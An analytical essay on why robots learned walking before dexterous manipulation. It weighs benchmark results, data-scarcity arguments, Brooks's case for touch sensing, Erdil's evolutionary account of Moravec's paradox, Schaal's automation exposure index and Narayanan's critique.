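The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. A version of the model that was not pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour succeeded 9% of the time. These results come from the company itself, but the strict rules and the number of trials make them more informative than most.

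All-or-nothing scoring lowers success rates on long tasks. A robot that picked up each toy with 96% reliability and no second tries would put away all 14 toys only 56% of the time. Real robots can try again. In one of Figure's videos, the robot missed the last object, changed its angle and picked it up. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that the same robot tidied the room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels. Most people could probably fold them in about a minute.

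Results from outside the big robot companies are mostly lower. *LM-X* (2026) compared its own model with two well-known ones, all given the same demonstrations, on seven real tasks with 20 trials each. LM-X succeeded in 73.5% of trials, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in 50.7% and π0.5 in 36.4%. LM-X's developers had an obvious interest in the outcome, and they chose robots that were rare or absent in its earlier training. Still, π0.5 did far worse here than in its makers' own tests, which suggests that success rates from one laboratory may not hold in another.

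*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested seven models in a standard light box to make such comparisons repeatable. One was ACT, an older and simpler method that learns from demonstrations without web training. ACT succeeded in 18% of trials on ten tasks like those it had trained on, and in 8% on eight tasks with unfamiliar conditions. It folded a towel in two of five attempts under familiar conditions and in none of five under unfamiliar ones.

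Robots also show signs of real flexibility. In August 2026, researchers taught a robot running a model called Gen-1.5 to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways on the table and swept the blocks in with it. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026) takes the model as a sign that robotics is approaching its GPT-3 moment. But one success in a demonstration is little evidence of how often the robot would succeed with other objects.

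### Robots at work

The robots already doing paid work mostly have narrow jobs. For ten months in 2025, an earlier Figure model fetched sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding at BMW's factory in South Carolina. BMW says the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. It also says the factory added safety barriers around the robot.

Physical Intelligence's partners have tried messier jobs. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) repeats the company's claim that a robot at a commercial laundry worked by itself 92% of the time. At that rate, people would be in control for nearly five minutes of every hour. Another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse with little human help. By October, partners were using the company's models to deburr machine parts and to drive a wheel loader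 in Utah with nobody in the cab. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) presents these jobs as demonstrations and gives no success rates.

Household robots still need human help with some tasks. 1X, which sells its NEO humanoid to early buyers for $20,000, lets owners book a remote expert to supervise tasks that the robot can't yet do alone. The Robot Games added a household contest in 2026, and judges gave half weight to any run in which a person had stepped in (Tao, 2026, *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*). Wai-keung Fung, of Cardiff Metropolitan University, concludes in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot can yet reliably do all the steps of laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing.

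### Why fingers are harder to simulate than feet

Reinforcement learning in simulation taught robots to run, but it has worked for hands only in special cases. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand almost entirely in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. The hand succeeded 60% of the time from a moderate scramble and 20% from the hardest. But it only had to handle one object, a cube made of hard parts whose shapes and joints the engineers could model in advance.

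Part of the difficulty is friction. Suppose two fingers hold an object of mass m, each pressing with force F. The object stays up if friction on the two sides can support its weight, so the robot needs

mg/2μ ≤ F ≤ F_crush,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ is the coefficient of friction and F_crush is the force at which the object breaks or buckles. A cup with a mass of 300 grams weighs about 3 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3 newtons, and if soap lowers μ to 0.1, with at least 15. A thin plastic cup may buckle before that.

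Domain randomisation works for walking because one cautious gait can cope with a wide range of floors, if a little slowly. But there may be no single grip that would hold a soapy glass and not crush a plastic cup. The robot has to recognise what it is holding and feel when it starts to slip, so the simulator must accurately model the first signs of slipping and the way a fingertip deforms. Small errors also matter more in handling, because a runner can correct a slight slide of the foot with the next step, while a glass that slides slightly may fall before the grip can be corrected.

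Soft objects are harder still to handle. Describing the position of a rigid mug takes six numbers, three for where it is and three for which way it faces. Describing a towel 50 centimetres square, with one point per square centimetre, takes about 7,500 numbers, and any part of the towel can fold over and touch any other. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* points out that a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to hold it, and that a slight slip of one finger can make the cloth bunch up. Rigid objects are also difficult to handle in groups. Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* describes stacked plates, slippery or fragile dishes, and racks that leave only about a centimetre for error.

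Poor simulation is only part of the problem, however. The household tasks in the BEHAVIOR-1K challenge take place entirely inside a simulator, so robots don't have to cope with differences between simulation and reality. The winning entry, described in Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, had 1,200 hours of demonstrations to learn from but completed only 12.4% of its test runs. It scored 26% when partial successes were counted. Chores are long, and they are harder to score than a race. A program can measure a runner's speed at every instant, but it has to recognise a tidy room to reward a robot for tidying. Engineers have therefore trained robot hands mainly with demonstrations, and the cost of collecting them is a large part of the dispute about why robots lag behind language models.

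### A test within movement

Legs are far older than skilled hands. Relatives of today's insects and crabs walked on the sea floor more than 500 million years ago, whereas grasping primate hands are roughly 56 to 71 million years old and the human version only a few million. Moravec reasoned that older abilities are harder to engineer, which implies that robots should have become good at handling objects before walking. They became good at walking first. This is only one pair of abilities, but it is a cleaner comparison than language against handling, since the same companies often work on both walking and handling, with the same machines.

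Four-legged robots are better evidence than humanoids, because walking upright on two legs is only about as old as the human line, while animal gaits like ANYmal's are ancient. ANYmal could run and get up after a fall in 2019, six years before the Robot Olympics.

A defender of Moravec could object that the sprint record is a low bar, because Moravec was talking about matching human skill and people are poor sprinters. A cheetah at Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds in 2012, much faster than any robot, while no other animal is as good with its hands as people are. So robots may have overtaken people at something natural selection never refined much in our ancestors, and may still lag at what it refined most. The objection is fair for records but weaker for everyday ability, since folding a towel takes no great talent and is still harder for robots than jogging for an hour.

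The strict duration rule judges difficulty by how long a step took to evolve, so its ranking of legs and hands depends on where we start counting. Vertebrates with limbs appeared about 370 million years ago, roughly 125 to 155 million years after the common ancestor of living vertebrates. If we count from a grasping primate hand, the human hand took 50 to 70 million years, and the rule wrongly ranks hands as easier than legs. If we count from a limb with digits, it took more than 350 million years, and the rule correctly ranks hands as harder.

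Robots became good at walking before they became good at handling objects, as animals did, but this order doesn't show that walking is a prerequisite either, because a machine can handle objects without walking. Physical Intelligence used a robot on a fixed base for some of its Olympic tasks, and one entrant in the Beijing household contest moved between rooms on wheels.

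## 2022 to 2026: why text was easier to learn from than movement

One possible explanation for why machines learned language before handling objects, which doesn't rely on evolution, is that the training data for language already existed. Modern AI learns mostly from records of what people have done. By 2022 people had put trillions of words online in a form that computers could read, but they had recorded almost nothing of what their muscles do or their fingertips feel.

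Text is also an unusually complete record. A writer's output is a string of characters, and the file contains all of them. A video of someone opening a jar shows the hand turning, but not how hard the fingers squeezed or what the person felt when the lid began to loosen.

### Counting both in hours

Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the training data of the largest language models at tens of trillions of tokens. At about 0.75 English words per token, 30 trillion tokens would be 22.5 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 171,000 years to read them without a break, or about 514,000 years at eight hours a day.

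Companies measure robot data in hours of recording. Physical Intelligence used just over 10,000 hours for its early model π0 (量子位, *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了*, 2026). *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) gives the figures for GR00T 2, which Nvidia announced in November 2026. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Nvidia has a million hours of tracked human movement and has released a tenth of it. The robotics company Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours.

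| Training data | Hours | Years without a break | How many times larger the text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for a large language model | 1.5 billion (reading time) | 171,000 | |
| Nvidia's Human-1M: video of people, with hand and head tracking | 1 million | 114 | 1,500 |
| GEN-1: wearable devices on people | 500,000 | 57 | 3,000 |
| GR00T 2: video of people | 403,000 | 46 | 3,700 |
| GR00T 2: robots under remote control | 23,500 | 2.7 | 64,000 |
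| π0: robots | 10,000 | 1.1 | 150,000 |

The biggest collections are recordings of people, and only the small ones include robots. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced 270,000 hours of data under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Five months later, the company said its base models had learned from people wearing cheap recording devices, without any robot data. So the apparent increase from one year of data to 57 years is partly a change in what companies count.

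An hour of reading and an hour of robot data also hold different amounts of information. A person reads about 20,000 tokens in an hour. A robot that logs its joints 50 times a second records 180,000 entries in that time, most of them nearly identical to the one before. The ratios in the table are only a rough guide to the size of the gap, and nobody knows how much robot data would be enough.

### The 100,000-year gap

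Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known version of this comparison in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view what a large vision-language model learns from. The largest set of robot demonstrations came to about one year. At current rates of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would be available in 100,000 years.

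Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years for text and images is realistic for a 2025 model, since by the conversions above, that much continuous reading is about 18 trillion tokens. But his arrival date wrongly assumes that companies will keep collecting one year of data per year. By that November, Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week, or 59 years of data per year. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years' worth would take about 1,700 years, or about 11 if the pace doubled annually. Goldberg probably meant the date as a provocation, since he also writes that he hopes to live to see general-purpose robots.

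Another example in the editorial suggests that the variety of robot data matters more than the number of hours. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is over 20 times as much as the largest set of demonstrations he knew of, but a robot could hardly learn to fold towels from it. Goldberg wants companies to start with jobs like this and expand to related ones, because a robot that does one task well enough to be useful collects data as it works, and that data helps with similar tasks. He has a commercial interest in this approach, though Waymo's cars also improved this way.

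### What a child takes in

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, argues that text supplies less data than vision. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) sets out his arithmetic. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain along a million nerve fibres, and LeCun assumed ten bytes a second for each fibre, which comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes for both eyes. A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens, at two bytes each, received 2 × 10¹³ bytes, less than a fiftieth as much.

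In a more recent version of the comparison, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun puts both the child's visual data and all the text on the internet at roughly 100 trillion bytes, so the child no longer has the lead. The child's figure may be too high, because estimates of what the optic nerves can carry run from about 1 million to 10 million bits a second, or 7 to 72 trillion bytes in four years.

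Whichever estimate is right, robots have plenty of video to learn from. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, as much as 19,000 four-year-olds have seen combined. Robots still haven't learned to handle objects from all this video, which suggests that watching isn't enough.

Children also learn by acting: when a child reaches for a cup, her brain can connect the command it sent to her arm with what she then saw and felt. Remote-control demonstrations contain similar pairs of images and movements. Video contains the images but no record of the movements, so there is nothing to compare the network's output with. Software can estimate some of the missing movements from the images, but force may not be visible. Someone holding a glass still might be pressing just hard enough to stop it slipping, or twice as hard, and the video would look the same.

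For language, too, a child needs far less data than a machine. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, nearly 4,000 times as many words. Language models learned very inefficiently, but they had an enormous supply of text. If robots needed the same multiple of a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours, they would need about 60 million hours of experience, or 60 times Nvidia's collection. There is no particular reason to expect the same multiple for movement, but 60 million hours is a much lower target than Goldberg's 100,000 years, or nearly 900 million hours.

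### Does more data produce better hands?

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, tested whether video of people can stand in for robot data. They used nearly 21,000 hours of video, mostly from head-mounted cameras worn in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the camera's movement and the positions of 21 points on the hand, then converted these into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 movable joints. The network learned to predict those angles as if an operator had chosen them. They then trained it on real robot demonstrations, usually only 100 per task.

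To measure the effect of scale, the researchers trained separate networks on five amounts of video between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. The results fit the formula

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

almost perfectly, where L is the error in predicting hand movements in unseen video and D is the amount of training video. The paper gives D in hours, but it must mean thousands of hours, since otherwise the error would be negative for the larger datasets. Each doubling of the data therefore lowers the error by about 0.002. The robot improved too. Its average score on five tasks, which included separating one card from a deck and transferring liquid with a syringe, rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with partial credit for unfinished attempts.

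This is good evidence that more data helps with fairly delicate work, even when the data is noisy and doesn't record forces. But the formula can't hold indefinitely, because with the published coefficients, which are rounded, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours of data. The improvement has to slow down before then, and Nvidia's collection is already a third of that size.

Other groups have found similar trends. In *UniWAM* (2026), average task completion rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of robot data to 0.67 with 5,000, and adding human video helped only once there were about 1,000 hours. Generalist found that each doubling of the data cut prediction error by a constant percentage. Its smallest networks, with a billion adjustable numbers, stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. According to 易, GR00T 2's progress score on 72 real tasks rose from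 50% to 70% with more human video. On 50 tasks the robot had never performed, it succeeded 40% of the time without demonstrations and 95% after five demonstrations of each task, which took less than three minutes to record.

Generalist's GEN-1 averaged 99% on three tasks, including folding boxes, after about an hour of robot data for each. The company's earlier model averaged 64%, and a version with no prior training averaged 19%. These figures come from Generalist, which says GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task it has tried.

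A robot that learns to do more kinds of task may not become more precise. It might learn to pick up almost anything, for example, and still be unable to thread a needle. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that work on scaling in robotics has mostly measured whether robots can cope with new objects and places, and has treated precision as largely separate.

Engineers can also generate data in simulation. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) describes a robot that played football in the real world after more than 140 years of simulated matches. Goldberg accepts that simulation works for walking, flying and backflips, but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Nvidia is more hopeful. In *Practice Makes Precise*, a post on the company's blog, Docca (2026) says researchers are now using simulators to teach robots to align gears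 and connect cables.

A lack of recorded data does not fully explain why handling objects was harder for robots to learn than walking. Nobody had recorded much walking data either, but engineers could generate it in simulation because footsteps are much easier to simulate than grips. Handling data is scarce partly because handling is complicated, so better records alone would not have ended the shortage.

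### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks once explained the difficulty of movement by its evolutionary age. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, which he published in September 2025, argues that the companies building humanoids are collecting the wrong data, an explanation that doesn't depend on evolutionary age. Brooks admits that language models astonished him by doing so well without any experience of the world.

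He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people already knew how to capture them. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and cameras and writing similarly preserve what viewers and readers need. Each technology could store a signal and replay it to someone far away, so engineers could be confident that the signal contained the important information. Nobody has developed comparable technology for touch.

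Touch is also complicated. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches and took about four times as long.

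Brooks concludes that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" and that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. The match demonstration doesn't quite support his claim about visual data. The woman did light the match, using her eyes and the feeling that remained in the rest of her hand. She had also learned the skill with normal touch, so it isn't clear how well someone who had never had normal touch would do. The demonstration shows that touch makes people much quicker and surer, which matters for a robot that has to be profitable, but it doesn't show that handling objects is impossible without touch.

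The *EgoScale* robot is a more direct test, because it used three cameras and its joint positions but no touch sensors. It could often separate a card or unscrew a bottle cap, so some dexterity is possible without touch. But when Zheng and colleagues left finger positions out of the human data and kept only wrist movement, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon. This result fits Brooks's view that the content of the data matters as well as the quantity, and makes it plausible that recording touch would help further.

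Remote control doesn't solve the problem, because operators can rarely feel what the robot is holding. Brooks likes an experimental MIT device that attaches a robot hand to a glove, so that the robot hand moves with the wearer's. The wearer feels resistance in the joints while sensors record what the robot's fingers touch. Such data would answer much of his objection, but he also thinks that people follow a flexible plan when they handle things, and that current training methods don't teach one. Brooks has a stake in the dispute, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

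### Mistakes, speed, hardware and money

Even with perfect data, robots would face some problems that chatbots don't. A language model can write millions of bad sentences during training without damaging anything, but a robot that practises in the real world breaks things, and a full-sized one can hurt people if it falls. Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from a full-sized robot when it is walking.

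Robots also have to react in time. A glass that slides off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. The fast version of GR00T 2 takes about 0.124 seconds to predict a movement, so it could make three predictions before the glass landed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored 74.8% on a test of robot control but took 18.56 seconds for each decision, a delay that would be too long to catch the glass but only annoying in conversation.

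Language models run on computers people already owned or knew how to build, whereas robots need hands that don't yet exist. The gripper with two parallel fingers dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. According to Brooks, no one has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. The lack of such hands could hold robots back for years after the software is ready.

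Lack of money is a less convincing explanation. By February 2026, investors were "pouring billions of dollars into humanoid robots" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and some of the money now goes directly towards closing the data gap. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a start-up that pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical work and that says three leading AI laboratories are among its customers. Spending on this scale is recent, so it may not have had its full effect. But researchers have been trying to make robots handle objects since about 1960, so the problem has not been neglected.

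### Telling the explanations apart

The data explanation and the duration rule often make the same predictions. Both predict that AI would master language before handling objects, so the fact that it did isn't evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ for abilities that evolved long ago but are well recorded. These should be easy to build if difficulty depends on data, and hard if it depends on evolutionary time.

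Naming objects in photographs is the best example so far. Programs did it poorly for decades, then overtook people within a few years of getting 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from. Better processors also helped, but the duration rule gives no reason to expect such a sudden change, since the age of eyes stayed the same. Progress on walking also sped up once engineers could generate practice in a simulator. Walking is a less clear example, though, because being easy to simulate may be part of what makes it easy to learn.

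Comparing languages also tests the role of data while holding evolutionary age constant. Every human language depends on the same recently evolved capacity, but some have billions of pages of text and others have almost none. If data matters most, models should be much worse at the poorly recorded languages. They generally are, although they can transfer much of what they learn from related languages. The duration rule does not predict this difference.

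Handling objects will be a better test once companies have recorded forces and touch on a large scale. Researchers could train two robots on the same hours of work, one with the touch recordings and one without, and compare how quickly each improves as the data grows. If touch made a large difference, Brooks's 2025 explanation would look better than his 1987 one. If robots with good hands, a sense of touch and tens of millions of hours of varied training data still fumbled, a shortage of data could no longer be the main reason.

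A defender of the duration rule could still reply that older abilities may need more data. Natural selection may have built so much into the human hand and brain that a child needs only a few years of practice, while a machine has to learn all of it from recordings. The two explanations would then be compatible, and evolutionary time would help predict how much data an ability requires. Nobody has measured this, because it would require comparable scores for language, vision and handling, and a score of 0.71 on card-sorting and syringe tasks has no obvious equivalent in prose.

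## 2024 to 2026: testing evolutionary age against the AI record

The amount of information a genome can hold partly determines how much natural selection could have built into a child's hand and brain. In December 2024, Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, used the genome's limited capacity to improve on Moravec's evolutionary explanation. He kept the idea that evolution made some abilities hard to copy, but ranked abilities by their age combined with selection pressure, meaning how strongly differences in an ability affected survival and reproduction. He also used the theory to predict which jobs machines would take first.

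### What fits in a genome

Erdil estimates that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If the strength of each took one byte to record, the brain would hold 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes (Erdil says 400). By either figure, the brain holds more than 100,000 times as much as the genome. Genes therefore cannot set the connections one by one. Erdil concludes that they can specify only broad features, such as the brain's layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts, and that experience has to supply the rest.

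If he is right, evolution worked more like trying out designs for a network than like training one. Moravec's "billion years of experience" would then have given old abilities good learning machinery, but it could not be a store of detailed knowledge like the one in a trained network.

The size of the genome limits how much information people can inherit, but not how useful that information is. A foal usually stands within about an hour of birth and walks soon afterwards, with almost no time to learn. A small set of inherited instructions can evidently produce a working gait, so we can't infer from the genome's size how much of any particular skill is innate.

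Erdil then considers whether the brain's remaining advantage over machines comes from computing power, data or algorithms. The brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, and a person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so a brain's "training" takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI models of 2024 were trained with at least that much computation, and with far more data than any person takes in. Erdil therefore reasons that wherever people are still better, their brains must be using better algorithms.

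Robots seem to support the idea that skills that evolved earlier are harder for AI. Nvidia's GR00T 2 learned from more hours of remote control than a four-year-old has been awake, but the child is still better at using a spoon. However, the child's waking hours include touch and the results of her own choices, so better data may explain her advantage.

The brain's algorithms are not better at everything. Erdil points out that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three hours to read that much.

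### Age and selection pressure

Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best for abilities that strongly affected survival and reproduction, so that selection favored improvements, and that are old enough for those improvements to have accumulated. Perception and movement meet both conditions, but the reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives a simpler version without the time condition, in which the abilities most innate to us are the ones most critical to survival, whether or not they are simple.

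Erdil uses communication to show that an ability's evolutionary age is not enough to predict how hard it is for machines. Animals have signalled for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He argues that an animal gains little by communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly, so selection hardly improved the ability until human culture began to develop quickly.

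This example is weak because it compares the speed of a cable with the speed of speech, and speed is not what made conversation hard for machines. Some animal signals have also been under strong selection, since a male songbird that attracts no mate leaves no offspring. But the general point is still right, because an ability can be ancient without having been refined much.

Extra time also helps only if a better design is still available. If selection had found the best possible eye 400 million years ago, the time since then would have added nothing. Erdil acknowledges this, but he takes machines' poor performance at some tasks as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that more evolution did lead to much better systems. This reasoning is partly circular, because the theory is supposed to explain that poor performance. A proper test needs a measure of selection pressure that doesn't depend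 on how well machines do.

### Human variation as a measure

Erdil proposes using how much people differ in an ability to predict how soon machines will match it. If selection has strongly optimized an ability, almost everyone should be good at it. He writes that nobody has genes that make their metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but genetic differences could easily make one person ten times as productive as another at mathematical research. He therefore suggests comparing the median person with the best after equal training, and expects machines to take over a task sooner when that gap is larger.

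This would also explain why Moravec's paradox surprises people. We judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. That makes chess look harder than language, and language harder than muscle control, although Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse.

Genetics gives his measure only mixed support. Selection removes inferior variants, but mutation keeps producing new ones, especially in traits that depend on many genes. In 1992 the geneticist David Houle compared 842 published estimates and found that traits closely tied to fitness vary *more*, relative to their average, than traits under weak selection. Houle's data did not cover human skills, but they suggest that treating low variation as a sign of strong selection is risky.

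Measuring variation also requires a scale. The fastest sprinter is less than twice as fast as many healthy young adults, but nobody can say in the same sense whether the best chess player is twice or a thousand times as good as an ordinary one.

The measure works especially poorly for language. Nearly every child learns to talk, and adults converse without effort, so low variation suggests that conversation is heavily optimised and should have been hard for machines. Language's recent origin suggests the opposite. Erdil relies on age here, and says it isn't surprising that chatbots came before autonomous robots. His order of chess, language and muscle control matches the order in which machines acquired them, but this is weak evidence because three abilities can come in only six orders and he was writing two years after the release of ChatGPT.

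Vision doesn't fit so well. Erdil's own opening example is drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which machines learned to do as well as people in the 2010s. Sight is ancient and very important for survival, yet machines learned this part of it before they could write fluently.

Erdil (2025) can explain the exception because he also gives data a role. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, he predicts that machines will first match people at tasks where they have "more of a data advantage and less of an algorithmic disadvantage". Large sets of labelled photographs could make up for worse algorithms. This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Unless someone decides in advance how much each factor counts, an old ability's early arrival can be explained by data and its late arrival by selection.

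### What Erdil predicted

Erdil predicted that machines would take over software engineering early, along with the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research. He also expected early progress on novels, music, digital art and the parts of senior management that can be done remotely. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate.

The forecasts for mathematics and software look accurate after two years. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. On METR's newer tasks with checkable answers, public models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. According to *Q3.5 Timelines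 Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's AI research is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Nothing comparable has happened in plumbing. Newman (2026) writes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that progress in physical AI is still mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos, and that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT.

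It isn't clear how much evolutionary reasoning contributed to the forecasts' success. By December 2024 many programmers were already using language models, and the models were improving quickly at mathematics. Someone who only extended those trends would have made several of the same forecasts.

Science is a better test because Erdil disagreed with an existing forecast. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published an influential index of how exposed different jobs were to language models, which found that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed. Erdil argued in his 2025 essay that such tasks should be *more* exposed to AI in general, since evolution had not given people especially efficient algorithms for scientific reasoning. He was right about mathematics. But mathematics also has an abundant written record and answers that a computer can check, so his success doesn't show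 that his evolutionary explanation was correct.

### Scoring 19,000 tasks

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's ideas into scores for the whole American labour market. He used O*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor that describes more than 900 occupations and over 19,000 tasks. Three language models, GPT o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave each task a score of 0, 1 or 2 on four factors, with 2 meaning the easiest to automate:

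| Factor | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Performance variance (PV) | Trained workers differ widely in how well they do the task |
| Data abundance (DA) | Many digital examples of the task exist |
| Tacit knowledge (TK) | The task needs little experience or judgement that is hard to put into words |
| Algorithmic efficiency gap (AG) | The human brain has little natural advantage, as with purely digital tasks |

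Only performance variance represents evolution directly. Schaal combined the scores for each occupation j as

Eⱼ = Σ wᵢ · ¼(PVᵢ + DAᵢ + TKᵢ + AGᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where the sum covers all the occupation's tasks i, and wᵢ is 2 for tasks central to the job and 1 for the rest. He then averaged the results from the three models.

The most exposed occupations were online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians. The least exposed were riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, oil and gas labourers, and people who repair furnace linings and other heat-resistant materials. Among broad categories, management, science and engineering ranked near the top, and construction, agriculture and maintenance near the bottom. Schaal warns that the high score for pharmacy technicians may be a mistake, because the models' scores varied more for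 that job than for any other, and Gemini tended to give high scores to anything with "technician" in its name.

The scores correlated at 0.72 with the index by Eloundou and colleagues, which rates whether GPT-4 could halve the time a task takes. Schaal interprets this as evidence that scoring tasks with AI is robust. That seems fair, since he used completely different instructions and got similar results. He also says the results are consistent with the evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox, which is true but only weak evidence for that explanation.

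One problem is that Schaal included the theory in his instructions to the models. He told them that if workers vary widely at a task, evolution has probably not adapted people to it, so it may be easier for machines. He also told them to give the lowest score on the algorithmic factor to tasks that require significant physical manipulation, such as plumbing repairs. This made low scores for construction and maintenance almost inevitable. Schaal notes that his results closely match Erdil's forecasts, but his instructions had largely built those forecasts into the scoring.

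The instructions also redefined variation as how much trained professionals differ, with taking blood as an example of low variance and designing trading strategies as an example of high variance. Neither example reveals much about how natural selection affected the human population, because traders' returns depend partly on luck and nurses who repeatedly failed to draw blood would probably lose their jobs.

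The 0.72 is a correlation between two sets of predictions, so it could be that high even if no job had been automated. Schaal cites research that found a correlation above 0.7 between Eloundou's index and people's actual use of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which is closer to observation. But if Eloundou's index correlates at 0.72 with Schaal's scores and at 0.7 with chatbot use, the correlation between Schaal's scores and chatbot use could be anything from about 0.01 to nearly 1. Chatbot use would be a poor test of the theory in any case, because a chatbot can't do physical work such as splicing a power line.

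The evolutionary factor, performance variance, also contributed relatively little to the agreement. In a regression that included eight older measures of automation, a one-point rise in Eloundou's measure went with a rise of 1.06 in the algorithmic score and 0.74 in the data score, but only 0.18 in performance variance. Most of the agreement seems to come from whether a task is digital and well documented. Even without a theory of evolution, one would expect a language model to help with such tasks.

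Schaal's scores tend to be high where three well-known indices from before the language models are low. One of those indices, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, treated tasks as easier to automate when people could specify them precisely. Schaal attributes the reversal to a real change in what machines can do. Only a record of which tasks machines later took over could show which indices were right.

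### Which tasks people count

Even a record of real automation can mislead if people remember mainly the surprising tasks. Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that the paradox is really about what AI researchers find worth working on. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each of four groups: easy for both people and machines, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for machines. Across all 100 tasks, human and machine difficulty are unrelated. But if researchers discuss all 50 tasks in the last two groups and only five from each of the first two, human and machine difficulty have a correlation of −0.67 among the tasks discussed.

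Researchers have good reason to set aside tasks that are hard for both people and machines. Narayanan notes that computer scientists have proved thousands of problems "NP-complete", which gives them strong reason to believe that no machine will ever solve the general case quickly, so they work on easier approximations. People also stop citing tasks as evidence for the paradox when machines get better at them, as happened with computer vision after the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. If tasks are removed from the list of hard ones as machines master them, the list will always seem to support the paradox.

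The same filter affects comparisons with evolutionary age. Warm-blooded animals have regulated their temperature for well over 100 million years, yet a cheap thermostat can regulate a room's. Hit songs are very recent, yet neither people nor machines can reliably predict them. Both cases count against the idea that old abilities are hard and recent ones easy, but the comparisons usually omit them.

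A few famous examples therefore cannot establish a general rule. Narayanan doubts forecasts of slow progress in robotics as much as forecasts of superhuman reasoning. He calls the robotics forecasts "false comfort" because a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as the one in vision.

### Open-ended reasoning at the end of 2026

Narayanan also disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. In January 2026 he wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". He thought machines did well mainly in closed fields such as chess, where the rules are fixed.

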